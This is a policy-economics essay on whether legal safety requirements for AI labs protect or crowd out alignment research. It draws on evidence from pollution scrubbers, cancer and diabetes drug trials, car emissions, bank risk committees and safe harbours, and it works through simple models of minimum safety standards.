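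Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, compared scrubbers at 180 generating units with the patents granted by the time each scrubber was installed. Of the scrubbers installed under the 90 percent rule, 44 percent removed exactly 90 percent and only 17 percent removed more. In the 1990s, 73 percent of new scrubbers removed at least 95 percent.

Patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but had almost no effect on how much pollution they removed. Patents from the 1990s lowered running costs and also increased removal. Popp estimates that a typical year's patents from that decade eventually raised removal by about 1.6 percentage points. To check whether older inventions had just been slow to reach power plants, Popp repeated the analysis assuming that a patent took seventeen years to have its greatest effect. The older patents still had almost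 no effect on removal.

Inventors filed more patents for controlling sulphur dioxide under the old rule, before 1990, than afterwards, so the rule was not bad for research in general. Cheaper scrubbers were useful to everyone who had to buy one. A legal duty can even start a line of research, as Hounshell found for nitrogen oxide controls, which inventors developed only after strict rules were in place. But the 90 percent rule seems to have displaced work on removing more than 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide, since no plant had a reason to pay for it.

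The comparison is imperfect because plants that still bought scrubbers in the 1990s may have had unusual reasons to want very good ones. Permits were much cheaper than analysts had predicted, and low-sulphur coal became cheaper when railways lowered their charges, so many plants cut emissions without a scrubber. Popp adjusted for coal prices and other regulations, but probably couldn't account for all of these reasons.

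The scrubber evidence supports rewarding AI labs for results beyond the pass mark, but doing so could crowd out more open-ended research. A lab that earned more for each improvement in its weapons test would have a reason to put a sixteenth person on testing, and then a seventeenth. In the model of two kinds of work, raising this kind of reward keeps reducing research. The permit market encouraged better removal of sulphur dioxide but gave plants no reason to study pollutants that the permits didn't cover.

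A regulator can also shift companies' research priorities by accepting an earlier sign of success. Makers of cancer drugs usually have to show that patients live longer, which protects patients from drugs that don't work. But these trials take longer when patients live longer. A trial for advanced prostate cancer that a private company paid for took three years, while one for an early stage of the disease, paid for by the US government's National Cancer Institute, took eighteen.

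*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) found the same pattern in cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials were for patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 10 percent of whom survived for five years. Only about 6,000 were for patients whose cancer had not spread, about 70 percent of whom survived that long. Fewer than about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

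This could be partly because early cancers are harder to study, or because even a planner who cared only about patients would prefer quick results. But the bias was stronger in privately funded trials. When a group's five-year survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, it had about 9 percent fewer publicly funded trials, and the drop in private trials was about 4 percentage points larger. Companies also have less time to profit from a slow project, because the patent term usually starts long before the drug goes on sale.

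Blood cancers were an exception. The FDA has long accepted surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for survival, for leukaemia and similar diseases. Doctors can count blood cells and examine bone marrow to see whether a treatment is working, without waiting years for survival data. Of the approved blood cancer drugs in the study, 92 percent had relied on a surrogate endpoint, compared with 53 percent of drugs for other cancers.

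Blood cancers had about 112 percent more trials than other cancers with similar survival rates, and their trials showed no bias against patients who live longer. Ease of study doesn't fully explain the extra trials, because blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials among patients with very poor survival, whose trials are short anyway. Budish and colleagues estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because long trials discouraged research that could have helped them.

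This is the best evidence in these industries that a measurable target can attract long-term research. But it concerns the number of trials, which are much more definite projects than open-ended research. The comparison also can't show whether the extra trials used new money or money that would have gone to other cancers.

The surrogate worked because blood counts are closely related to survival, and doctors had decades of patient records to confirm it. Alignment researchers have no measure with a comparable record. If they found one, a regulator could use it to reward progress on problems that take many years to solve. But if the regulator adopted a poor measure too soon, labs might work on improving their scores instead of safety, as the German banks in effect did with their estimates of default.

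## How legal duties can fund research that would be cut

The crowding-out argument assumes that a lab would have kept its researchers without the law, but a lab short of money or behind its rivals might have dismissed them. In that case, a law that took up two-fifths of the researchers' time could leave more open-ended research than no law would. The argument that a legal duty protects safety research has four steps, and any of them can fail.

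1. Labs fund too little safety research, or are likely to cut it, when no law requires it. A lab pays the whole cost, but rivals can use whatever it publishes, and many of the people a dangerous model might hurt are not its customers. Some labs have already closed safety teams. But a lab may keep the research for commercial reasons, and the duty would then protect something that was never in danger.
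2. The duty makes the research expensive to cut. A lab can't easily dismiss the only people who can run a test it needs before a release. This protects only the work that the law requires, though, and a lab may find a small fine cheaper than a large team.
3. The lab meets the duty with researchers. It could instead pay lawyers to write its risk framework and an outside company to run its tests. Safety spending would rise, but no researcher's job would be any safer.
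4. The researchers keep some time for work beyond the duty. Their manager might fill the whole week with tests and reports, and the team would survive without doing any open-ended research.

### A break-even condition

In the imaginary lab, thirty people do open-ended research. Let *q* be the probability that, without a rule, the lab cuts all thirty. The expected number of researchers is then 30(1 − *q*). With a rule, suppose the team is sure to survive but has to spend part of its time on compliance work. If it keeps a share *x* of its time for open-ended research, the lab has the equivalent of 30*x* full-time researchers. The rule increases expected open-ended research when

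*x* > 1 − *q*.

If the team keeps 60 percent of its time, *x* is 0.6, and the rule helps only if the lab had more than a 40 percent chance of cutting the team. If that chance was 50 percent, the rule raises the expected number of researchers from 15 to 18. If it was 20 percent, the rule lowers the number from 24 to 18.

The condition assumes that the team stays the same size and is certain to survive under the rule. If the lab hired ten more people because of the rule, and the team of forty still kept 60 percent of its time for research, it would do the work of 24 researchers, and the rule would help whenever *q* was above 20 percent. If the team stayed at thirty but had a 10 percent chance of losing its funding even under the rule, *q* would have to be above 46 percent.

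It also matters whether the same people do both kinds of work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate easily measured tasks from the rest would stop testing from taking up researchers' time, but it would also remove the legal protection they get from doing required testing. Suppose the lab moves twelve of the thirty researchers into a testing team and leaves eighteen on research that no law requires. The lab can still cut those eighteen, with the same probability as before. The table shows the expected number of full-time researchers in each case.

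| Chance of a cut (*q*) | No rule | Rule, one shared team | Rule, separate teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 18 | 16.2 |
| 20% | 24 | 18 | 14.4 |
| 40% | 18 | 18 | 10.8 |
| 60% | 12 | 18 | 7.2 |
| 80% | 6 | 18 | 3.6 |

Separate teams do worst in every row because the lab has fewer researchers and can still dismiss them. If the lab hired its twelve testers from outside, separate teams would do the same as no rule.

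Protection is worth more over a longer period. With a 15 percent chance of a cut each year, an unprotected team has an 85 percent chance of surviving the first year but only a 52 percent chance of surviving four. If *x* is 0.6, the rule reduces expected research in each of the first three years and increases it from the fourth. After six years, total expected research is higher with the rule than without it, provided the rule stays in force.

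Outsiders can't observe *q*, and people inside a lab may not know it either. The safety staff who cite upcoming regulation in their budget requests presumably find that it helps, but we can't tell from this how many teams would otherwise have closed. Older industries offer better evidence because researchers can compare companies before and after a duty took effect, or compare covered companies with others.

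### Heart trials for diabetes drugs

In 2007, a pooled analysis of earlier trials suggested that Avandia, a widely used diabetes drug, might increase the risk of heart attacks, as Mezher (2020) recounts in *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*. Companies had won approval for such drugs by showing that they lowered blood sugar. In December 2008, the FDA began asking companies to also rule out a large increase in heart risk for every new type 2 diabetes drug, even if earlier studies had raised no concerns.

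*Saxagliptin for the treatment of type 2 diabetes mellitus* gives the precise pass marks. A company compared the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among patients taking its drug with the rate among other patients. A ratio of 1 meant no difference. To get approval, the company had to show with 95 percent confidence that the ratio was below 1.8. If it couldn't yet rule out a ratio above 1.3, it had to run another trial after the drug went on sale.

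These limits required very large trials. For a drug that has no effect on the heart, a company that wants a 90 percent chance of passing needs to observe roughly

42 / (ln *R*)²

heart attacks, strokes and deaths, where *R* is the limit and the two groups of patients are equal in size. That is about 122 for a limit of 1.8 and about 611 for a limit of 1.3. If 2 percent of patients have such an event each year, reaching 611 means following about 7,600 patients for four years. The actual trials were about that big. *Evaluating the cardiovascular safety of new medications for type 2 diabetes* counted seventeen, finished or under way, with more than 140,000 patients in all.

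Many people expected the cost to drive companies away. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Diabetes drug delays stir controversy* reports that more than a hundred diabetes drugs were in development when the FDA issued its guidance, and that the publisher of a diabetes newsletter predicted "millions of dollars and more years" of extra work. In AJMC's *Impact of Cardiovascular Evidence on Diabetes*, a diabetes expert describes widespread talk that the trials had made companies less keen on diabetes drugs. But when the FDA's advisers reviewed the guidance in 2018, they agreed almost unanimously that it had been good for the field, according to Pink Sheet's *Tearing Down The Goalposts (Part 3)* (2018). Neither side had a count of the drugs that companies gave up because of the guidance, so the advisers could judge only the trials that companies had run.

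The FDA had asked whether the drugs raised cardiovascular risk, and all eight trials completed by October 2018 found no excess risk, according to AJMC's *After FDA Panel Vote, Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials*. Several trials also found benefits for the heart and kidneys that were not among their original main aims, according to the American College of Cardiology's *2020 FDA Guidance for Diabetes Drug Development* (2021). *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit* names six trials with unexpected benefits, including one in which the drug canagliflozin helped patients' kidneys. Doctors now prescribe drugs in canagliflozin's class for heart failure and kidney disease, even to people without diabetes. Another trial found more hospital admissions for heart failure, a danger that the FDA's pass mark didn't cover.

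This is strong evidence that a legal duty can lead companies to fund valuable research they would probably not have done otherwise. A company that only had to show lower blood sugar had little reason to follow 8,000 patients for years, though a few might have done so in the hope of advertising a benefit. The discoveries came from compliance work rather than from researchers' spare time, and they were possible because the trials were large and recorded much more than the law required. An AI lab would likewise learn more from a required test if it kept full records of the model's behaviour rather than only a pass or fail.

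The advisers were far more divided on whether to continue, voting 10 to 9 to keep the requirement for all new diabetes drugs. After eight trials with reassuring results, a ninth was likely to provide less new information than the first. In March 2020, the FDA proposed longer and broader safety testing before approval and withdrew the 2008 guidance, according to Citeline's *Type 2 Diabetes Drugs Can Skip Cardiovascular Outcome Trials*.

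### Paying for studies in children

The United States tried a reward as well as a duty to get medicines tested in children. Since 1997, companies that carry out the pediatric studies the FDA requests have received six more months of protection from generic competitors. Companies had done little research in children before then, but from 1998 to May 2008 they completed more than 300 studies under the programme, which led to 148 changes in drug labels, according to *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA*. About half of the studies tested whether a drug worked in children, and most of the others looked at dosing or safety.

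*The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants Despite an Approved Alternative* summarises a 2018 study by Sinha and colleagues of 141 of these trials. The median cost of investment was $36.4 million, and the reward was generous, with a median net return of $176 million for the 48 drugs with financial data. But six extra months are worth most for drugs that sell well to adults, which may not be the drugs children most need. *Pharmaceutical research in paediatric populations and the new EU Paediatric Legislation* notes that earlier research by Li and colleagues found very high returns for best-selling drugs and losses for some others.

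Companies didn't always do the research themselves. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* looked at four cancer drugs. Their makers spent $156 million on twelve trials in children and earned between $42 million and $741 million per drug from the extra protection. The Children's Oncology Group, a network of hospitals and universities, ran nine of the twelve trials. Only one of the four drugs won approval for use in children, though a trial is also useful if it shows that a drug doesn't help children.

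Although it makes little difference to sick children who employs the researchers, the argument about AI labs depends on it, because the third step requires the lab to keep its own researchers. Outside evaluators that a lab hires under the EU code may do excellent work, but they usually have access to the model only during the evaluation, so they can't stay on to study something odd they noticed. Hiring them also does nothing to protect the lab's thirty alignment researchers.

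The EU relies more on compulsion. Companies developing a new medicine there must plan studies in children unless regulators grant a waiver, and they can earn longer protection from competition for doing so. *Changing incentives to ACCELERATE drug development for paediatric cancer* cites an estimate that this cost the industry €16.8 billion from 2008 to 2015. The rewards over roughly the same period came to about €0.9 billion. Yet companies working on cancer drugs commonly obtained a waiver or a postponement, and childhood cancer remained one of the areas with the greatest unmet need. A legal duty can lead companies to spend heavily and still leave the hardest and least profitable research undone.

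### Cleaner cars

In 1961, American carmakers voluntarily began fitting a device to cars sold in California to reduce engine fumes, but they then made little effort to develop other pollution controls, according to *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007). This fits the first step of the funding argument, because people who breathed the fumes had no way to pay carmakers for cleaner exhausts, and a driver who bought a cleaner car got only a tiny part of the benefit.

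In 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 1975, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. Existing technology couldn't achieve this, and executives including Lee Iacocca warned that the requirement "could prevent continued production of automobiles". The law set limits in grams per mile and let the companies choose how to meet them.

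Lee and colleagues found 2,098 patents on emission controls that companies had applied for between 1970 and 1998. They measured how strict the rules were using official estimates of how much pollution equipment added to the cost of a car. They also accounted for the total number of car patents, in case inventors were patenting more of everything.

Patenting rose sharply in the early 1970s, then declined from the middle of the decade to fewer than fifty patents a year. It rose again in the late 1980s and 1990s, when California and then Congress tightened the limits. Higher equipment costs were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, but the relationship was weakly negative in 1978–81, although costs were still rising. Congress had postponed the deadlines in 1977, which may have made the work less urgent. Engineers may also have already invented most of what they needed.

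Unlike the scrubber rule for power stations, the limits for cars let companies search widely for solutions. Honda redesigned the engine, Chrysler made its engines burn a leaner mixture of fuel and air, and Ford and General Motors developed different kinds of catalytic converters, which turn pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases. New cars eventually emitted over 95 percent less of the three pollutants.

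Much of the research took place outside the companies that had to obey the law. Of the fifteen firms with the most patents, ten were suppliers, such as Corning and Engelhard. But carmakers also patented more when the limits were stricter, so they didn't leave the whole problem to their suppliers. The published version of the study, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011), also reports that American firms temporarily became more innovative than foreign ones in the early years.

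The evidence has two important gaps. The patent data start in the year Congress passed the amendments, so they don't show how much research companies were doing before. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know whether the extra research displaced other projects. An engineer who moved from brakes to catalytic converters would add to the count of emission patents, but the study would not record the lost brake research.

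Car emissions are also easier to regulate because anyone with the right equipment can measure exhaust. Congress could limit hydrocarbons to 0.41 grams per mile without knowing how a carmaker would meet the limit. Alignment has no equally reliable measure, so a legislature couldn't force progress on it in the same way.

### Compliance tools with other uses

Researchers can't do other work while they run a required test, but several departments can use the same software and data at once. A company that buys better systems to satisfy a regulator may therefore find them useful for work the regulator never mentioned.

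*RegTech*, by Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues, gives an example from American broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers. After the discovery of several large frauds, the Securities and Exchange Commission tightened its rules for broker-dealers that hold customers' money and securities. From 2014, these firms had to report on their internal controls, including those that kept customers' assets separate from their own. Broker-dealers that passed customers' assets to another firm didn't have to do this, so the researchers could use them for comparison. The sample had 3,317 firms, according to Texas McCombs' *Regulatory Tech Costs Can Have Benefits, Too*.

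The affected firms became 16 percent more likely to install software that combines a company's records in one system. They also used 19 percent more servers, and their technical compliance jobs increased by over 10 percent. So they met the duty partly by hiring technical staff, not just by buying software or paying lawyers.

With better records, the firms could add programs for managing employees' communications and customer accounts. The likelihood of a customer complaint or an employee misconduct incident fell by four percentage points. Most such incidents involve problems such as unsuitable advice and excessive trading, which the new rule didn't cover. Charoenwong and colleagues also found that when the pandemic sent most employees home, firms that already had better technology were better at avoiding complaints.

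These benefits were worth far less than the systems cost. Technology budgets rose by 24 percent and profits fell by 14 percent. At the smallest firms, the damages avoided were worth less than a tenth of the increase in the technology budget. Frontier labs are much larger and could bear such costs more easily, but the study shows that a duty can be expensive even when it has useful side effects.

An AI lab might get a similar benefit from having to report safety incidents. To find the incidents, it would need searchable records of what its AI agents had done, and alignment researchers could use the same records to study why models misbehave. If this made each hour of their research a third more productive, a team that kept 60 percent of its research time would get 80 percent as much done as before. The rule would then increase the expected amount of research if the lab would otherwise have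 had more than a 20 percent chance of cutting the team. Without the productivity gain, that chance would have to be more than 40 percent.

### Risk committees on bank boards

A company can satisfy some duties by changing how it is organised. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board committee to oversee risk. Banks with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer.

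Balasubramanyan and colleagues (*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) tested whether creating a risk committee or post because of Dodd-Frank made banks safer. They compared banks that did so with banks that already had one, and banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it. Of 120 statistical tests, using measures such as swings in the share price and the amount of bad loans, 83 percent showed no significant effect. Risk was significantly higher in 14 percent of the tests. It was significantly lower in 3 percent, which is no more than chance would produce.

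Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, also found no reduction in risk at banks that the law had forced to create a committee. Banks that had created one voluntarily were safer by some measures, especially if the members were risk experts, though their share prices were more volatile. A cautious bank is more likely both to create a committee and to lend carefully, so the committee may not have caused the difference. However, at least one other analysis of the same law concluded that forced committees did reduce risk.

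In interviews, committee chairs described real monitoring, such as questioning the chief risk officer without the chief executive in the room, but regulatory tasks limited how much of it they could do. Their average estimate was that these tasks took about 54 percent of meeting time, leaving 46 percent for everything else. If a lab's alignment researchers had the same share of their time left for research, *x* would be 0.46, and the rule would increase their research only if the lab had more than a 54 percent chance of cutting the team. A board committee is very different from a research team, but few studies measure how much time a legal duty leaves for other work.

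In the case of the diabetes trials, the FDA asked for evidence that a company could get only by doing research. Dodd-Frank required banks to have a committee with certain responsibilities, and a bank could comply without learning anything new about its risks. The laws that require AI labs to publish risk frameworks fall in between. A lab could write a framework with a few lawyers and its existing test results, unless regulators or auditors insisted on evidence that the lab didn't yet have.

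### What remains after a repeal

In May 2018, Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks must have a risk committee to $50 billion, which freed many medium-sized banks from the requirement. The following January, 93 percent of the directors and executives surveyed from banks with $10 billion to $50 billion in assets said their bank still had one, according to Bank Director's *Banks Regain Sovereignty Over Risk Practices* (2019). The same law stopped requiring these banks to run stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession. Among respondents from banks above $10 billion, 60 percent said their bank would keep its tests as they were, and almost a third said it would scale them back.

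A partner at the accounting firm that sponsored the survey thought few banks would abandon a committee they had already invested in. That seems plausible for something as cheap as a committee. But the survey took place only eight months after the change, and banks may have been waiting to see whether the requirement would return. Stress tests cost more, and banks were more willing to reduce them.

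Electric cars were a much more expensive commitment. Carmakers had spent heavily on them because they expected high demand, lasting subsidies and strict emission limits. Then in 2025 Congress ended the $7,500 federal tax credit for buyers and reduced the fines for missing fuel-economy targets to zero. The Environmental Protection Agency repealed its greenhouse gas limits for cars in 2026.

Carmakers responded with write-downs, recording that they no longer expected to recover money they had invested. Ford took about $19.5 billion in charges, and General Motors took $6 billion for cutting production of electric cars and batteries, according to the German trade report *Schlechtes E-Auto-Geschäft* from Autohaus. 虎嗅网's Chinese industry analysis *西方发起第二轮纯电竞争* (2026) puts the total for the world's major carmakers at $55 billion by early 2026. Campbell (2025), in *'The Operating Reality Has Changed'*,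 took Ford's write-down as a sign that the market for electric cars was collapsing without mandates.

But the write-downs mostly cover factories and equipment that had lost value, cancelled models and compensation for suppliers, so they don't measure research. Ford stopped making its large electric pickup, the F-150 Lightning, and its American electric car sales fell by about 60 percent in the first half of 2026. Yet it continued to develop a new platform for cheaper electric vehicles. The first, a pickup with a base price of $28,350, is due to reach customers in autumn 2027. Honda cancelled some electric models planned for production in North America, but kept working on its next electric platform and on solid-state batteries, which could store more energy.

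The companies seem to have protected some research that could lead to profitable cars, while cutting products that depended on subsidies and optimistic forecasts. An AI lab might likewise keep alignment research that helped it build better models and drop tests that only a regulator wanted. Research with no obvious commercial use would be at greater risk, as it was before the law.

The repeal of emission limits was only one reason for the cuts. Insider Monkey's *Tesla (TSLA), Ford (F), and GM (GM) Face a Weaker EV Market* describes a Reuters investigation that attributed the cuts mainly to the end of the tax credit, which was a subsidy for buyers and not a duty on carmakers. Demand had also grown more slowly than companies expected, and large electric vehicles were hard to sell at a profit. But carmakers also had reasons to keep investing in electric vehicles that didn't depend on American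 law, including Chinese competition and the EU's emission limits. Similarly, if Congress overrode California's AI law without replacing it, labs that sold their models in Europe would still need people to evaluate them.

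## When the legal minimum becomes the maximum

A law may keep a lab's safety staff employed and still limit what they achieve, if the lab stops improving once it meets the legal minimum. A lab might stop there because it gets no legal credit for doing better, because a safe harbour removes its liability for any harm that remains, or because it fears that better results will lead the regulator to raise the minimum.

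Suppose a law requires AI models to refuse at least 90 percent of dangerous requests in a named test. A lab that would otherwise have reached 80 percent will improve to 90, which makes its models safer, but it has no legal reason to go on to 95. A lab that would have reached 95 percent anyway, to please its customers, has no obvious reason to fall back to 90.

Firms cluster at a legal minimum because the law gives them no credit for exceeding it, as when power stations bought scrubbers that removed exactly 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide. This lack of credit can explain why a firm would do less than it would have done with no law only if customers start to treat every model that passes as equally safe. Safe harbours and the fear of a higher minimum can also explain why a firm would do less.

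### What a safe harbour takes away

If a lab pays 1 for each unit of safety work and expects to cause, and pay for, harm equal to 400 divided by the number of units, its total cost is lowest at 20 units. At that point it spends 20 on the work and expects to pay 20 in damages.

The lab does 20 units of safety work when it is liable for damages. If a new law exempts any lab that has done 12 units from paying damages, the lab will do only 12. Its total cost, including expected damages, falls from 40 to 12, and the expected harm rises from 20 to 33. A law that required 12 units but left the lab liable would change nothing, because the lab would still do 20.

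| Work the safe harbour requires | Work the lab does | Cost to the lab | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 33 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 13 |
| 38 | 38 | 38 | 11 |
| 45 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

A demanding safe harbour can make the lab more careful, because the lab will do up to 40 units of work to escape liability. But the regulator has to know roughly how much the work and the liability would cost the lab, because a requirement below 20 units reduces safety and the lab will ignore one above 40.

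American carmakers got protection of this kind from the 1984 rule on airbags and automatic belts. Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda Accord that had seat belts but no airbag, then sued Honda for not fitting one. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the federal rule blocked her claim, because the government had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. Under the statute, compliance did not exempt anyone from ordinary liability, but the Court held that this did not protect claims that conflicted with the rule's purpose. In 2011 the Court allowed a similar claim against Mazda over a rear lap belt, because giving carmakers a choice was not an important aim of the rule in that case.

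### Medical devices that lost their protection

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class III devices usually need full approval based on clinical evidence. Makers of Class II devices normally show that a new product is equivalent to one already on sale, and most makers of Class I devices only have to register their facilities. In the 1990s, going through the FDA's process substantially protected firms from lawsuits over Class III and many Class II devices, but not Class I devices. Moving a device from Class II to Class I therefore removed a minimum safety requirement and any protection from lawsuits that came with it.

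Rogers studied medical devices that the FDA moved to a less strictly regulated class. On its own initiative, the agency moved twelve types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II. A larger group, including ventilator tubing, went from Class II to Class I. Rogers compared each type with devices that had similar records beforehand, devices for similar ailments, and devices that the FDA reclassified only later. Firms found the changes hard to predict, and the reclassified devices had not been diverging from the comparison devices before the announcements.

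After the move from Class III to Class II, patent filings rose by about 140 percent and device submissions by about 315 percent, relative to devices with similar records. The firms with the least FDA experience increased their submissions most. Serious injuries didn't change consistently, though hospitalisations may have risen. After the move from Class II to Class I, the increase in patents was smaller and could have been due to chance, but hospitalisations were 61 to 71 percent lower than Rogers would have expected without the change. The probability that a device type had at least one new patent emphasising safety in a given year roughly doubled, from about 5 percent.

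Rogers checked in two ways whether the threat of lawsuits caused the improvement. If it did, large firms should have responded more than small ones, because a small firm can go bankrupt instead of paying. Large firms did respond more. Reclassification should also have made no difference to the safety of devices that had already lost their legal protection, and when the FDA moved a group of such devices from Class II to Class I in 2015, their safety didn't improve.

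The estimates depend heavily on the comparison devices. Before the change, the device types that moved to Class I averaged 0.14 hospitalisations a year, yet the estimated fall relative to similar devices is 1.77 a year. The fall can be larger than the starting level only if reports about the comparison devices rose a lot. Rogers got similar results after adjusting for how often doctors used the devices, but could make that adjustment for only fifteen types. The FDA had also picked devices with good safety records, so riskier ones might have responded differently.

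The old legal minimum probably did hold safety down for large device makers, because it came with protection from lawsuits. This result is harder to apply to AI for two reasons. First, lighter regulation worked best for old technologies. Rogers estimates that it stopped increasing the share of serious incidents once a device type was about 30 years old, for moves out of Class III, or 63 years old, for moves out of Class II. Frontier models are much younger, and researchers are still finding out how they fail. Second, a frontier lab can pay for most accidents, but a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth would put it in the position of Rogers's small firms.

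### Carmakers that agreed not to do better

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned their exhaust. The cleaning system injects a urea solution called AdBlue, which turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust more thoroughly, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

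At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. This assured each company that its rivals would not clean exhaust much better than the law required, although they all had the technology to do so. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. It did not find that the companies had colluded over software for cheating in emissions tests.

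The companies would have had nothing to gain from an agreement if the legal limit had removed every reason to make cleaner cars. They evidently thought one of them might win customers with cleaner exhaust, which would have forced the others to spend more too. The decision doesn't establish how much cleaner the cars would have been without the agreement.

An older American case involved the law more directly. In January 1969, the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring since 1953 to slow the development and installation of smog controls. The companies had agreed to share their patents without royalties, so none could get ahead by inventing a better device. The government also alleged that they had agreed that none would introduce new controls before the others.

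Under California law, exhaust controls became compulsory once the state had certified two workable devices, so a carmaker that demonstrated one would have helped trigger the requirement. The carmakers told the state they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In June 1964 California certified four devices from independent companies, and the carmakers then fitted their own to 1966 models. They settled the federal case later in 1969 without admitting the charges, so no court decided whether they had conspired.

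The safety standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could bring careless labs up to a common minimum. The three companies could also use it to agree not to exceed that minimum, and competition authorities would have good reason to investigate such an agreement.

### Holding back to keep the floor low

Even without colluding, a firm can worry that its own success will become next year's requirement. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) models a regulator that wants an industry to develop cleaner technology but can't commit to a standard in advance. Because the regulator sets the standard after seeing what firms can do, firms have a reason to suppress innovation to get a weaker standard, which leaves society worse off.

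Suppose a lab could develop a training method that raises its refusal rate from the required 90 percent to 97 percent. The method would cost 12 and bring in 20 from customers who want a safer model, for a gain of 8. But the regulator might conclude that 97 percent is achievable and require it of every future model, which would cost the lab another 15. If the chance of that is 40 percent, the lab still expects to gain 2, but if it is 60 percent, the lab expects to lose 1 and is better off not developing the method.

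This calculation changes if the higher floor hurts rivals more than it hurts the lab. If it cost competitors so much that the lab gained 10 in extra business, the method would be worth at least 3 even if the regulator was certain to raise the floor. Puller also considers this incentive, which can lead firms to innovate more in an industry with few competitors. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of health and safety standards, describes conditions in which companies seek stricter standards for their own products and give regulators the scientific information to support them.

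Ng, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, similarly argues that a firm can gain by introducing a cleaner and more expensive technology before the law requires it, because regulators use evidence of what is feasible to set future standards. A lab with a clear lead in safety might do the same, but a lab level with or behind its rivals would have more reason to keep quiet about what is feasible.

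### A floor for one firm can make another do less

Frontier labs sell access to their models to other companies, which adapt them for particular uses. Some people would rather regulate those uses than the general-purpose model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a weak minimum safety standard for the companies that adapt a model could make the final product less safe.

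Their simplest model has one developer and one specialist, such as a company that turns a general model into software for clinical notes. The developer brings the technology to a safety level *a*, then the specialist raises it to *b*. The safer the product, the more revenue it earns, and each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. In the basic example the revenue is *b*. If the two firms split it equally, the developer's profit is

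*b*/2 − *a*²

and the specialist's is

*b*/2 − (*b* − *a*)².

With no regulation, each firm adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. Now suppose a law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49. The developer can then skip safety work entirely, because the specialist will have to reach 0.49 alone or abandon the product. The developer's profit rises from 0.188 to 0.245, the specialist's falls almost to zero, and the product is slightly less safe than it was with no law.

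A lower floor can do more damage. With an equal split, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the developer stop work, and the product ends up at the floor. At a floor of 0.375, the product is a quarter less safe than it would be without the law. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by stopping, so it carries on as before. The table shows results for several floors, all with an equal split.

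| Floor | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist only | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

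A strong minimum safety standard for the specialist alone raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. The developer does just enough work to keep the specialist in business. Compared with no regulation, minimum standards for both firms double the safety level, and each firm earns a third more.

The firms could have agreed to these higher levels without a law, but neither could trust the other to keep the agreement. Once the developer had done its part, the specialist would have earned more by adding 0.25 than by adding the promised 0.5. A legal requirement makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

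A floor can backfire with other numbers too. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the two firms share revenue in fixed proportions, some floor below the safety level they would reach without regulation will reduce safety if it applies only to the specialist. They also simulated nearly 50,000 cases in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety, and found the same effect when a weak floor applied mainly to the specialist. In an article for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer argues that policymakers should ask what they need each company to contribute, rather than which single company is best placed to prevent harm.

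### A model in which the floor doesn't backfire

Tsoy (2026) reached a different result in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer service chatbot. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation or pays a penalty.

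Each agency has a level of safety training that it finds worth paying for. If that level is 100, the agency adds 70 when the provider supplies 30, and 90 when the provider supplies 10. Requiring agencies to ensure a total of at least 80 therefore changes nothing. Requiring 120 raises the total to at least 120, and the provider does at least as much as before. A minimum for the provider doesn't reduce the total either.

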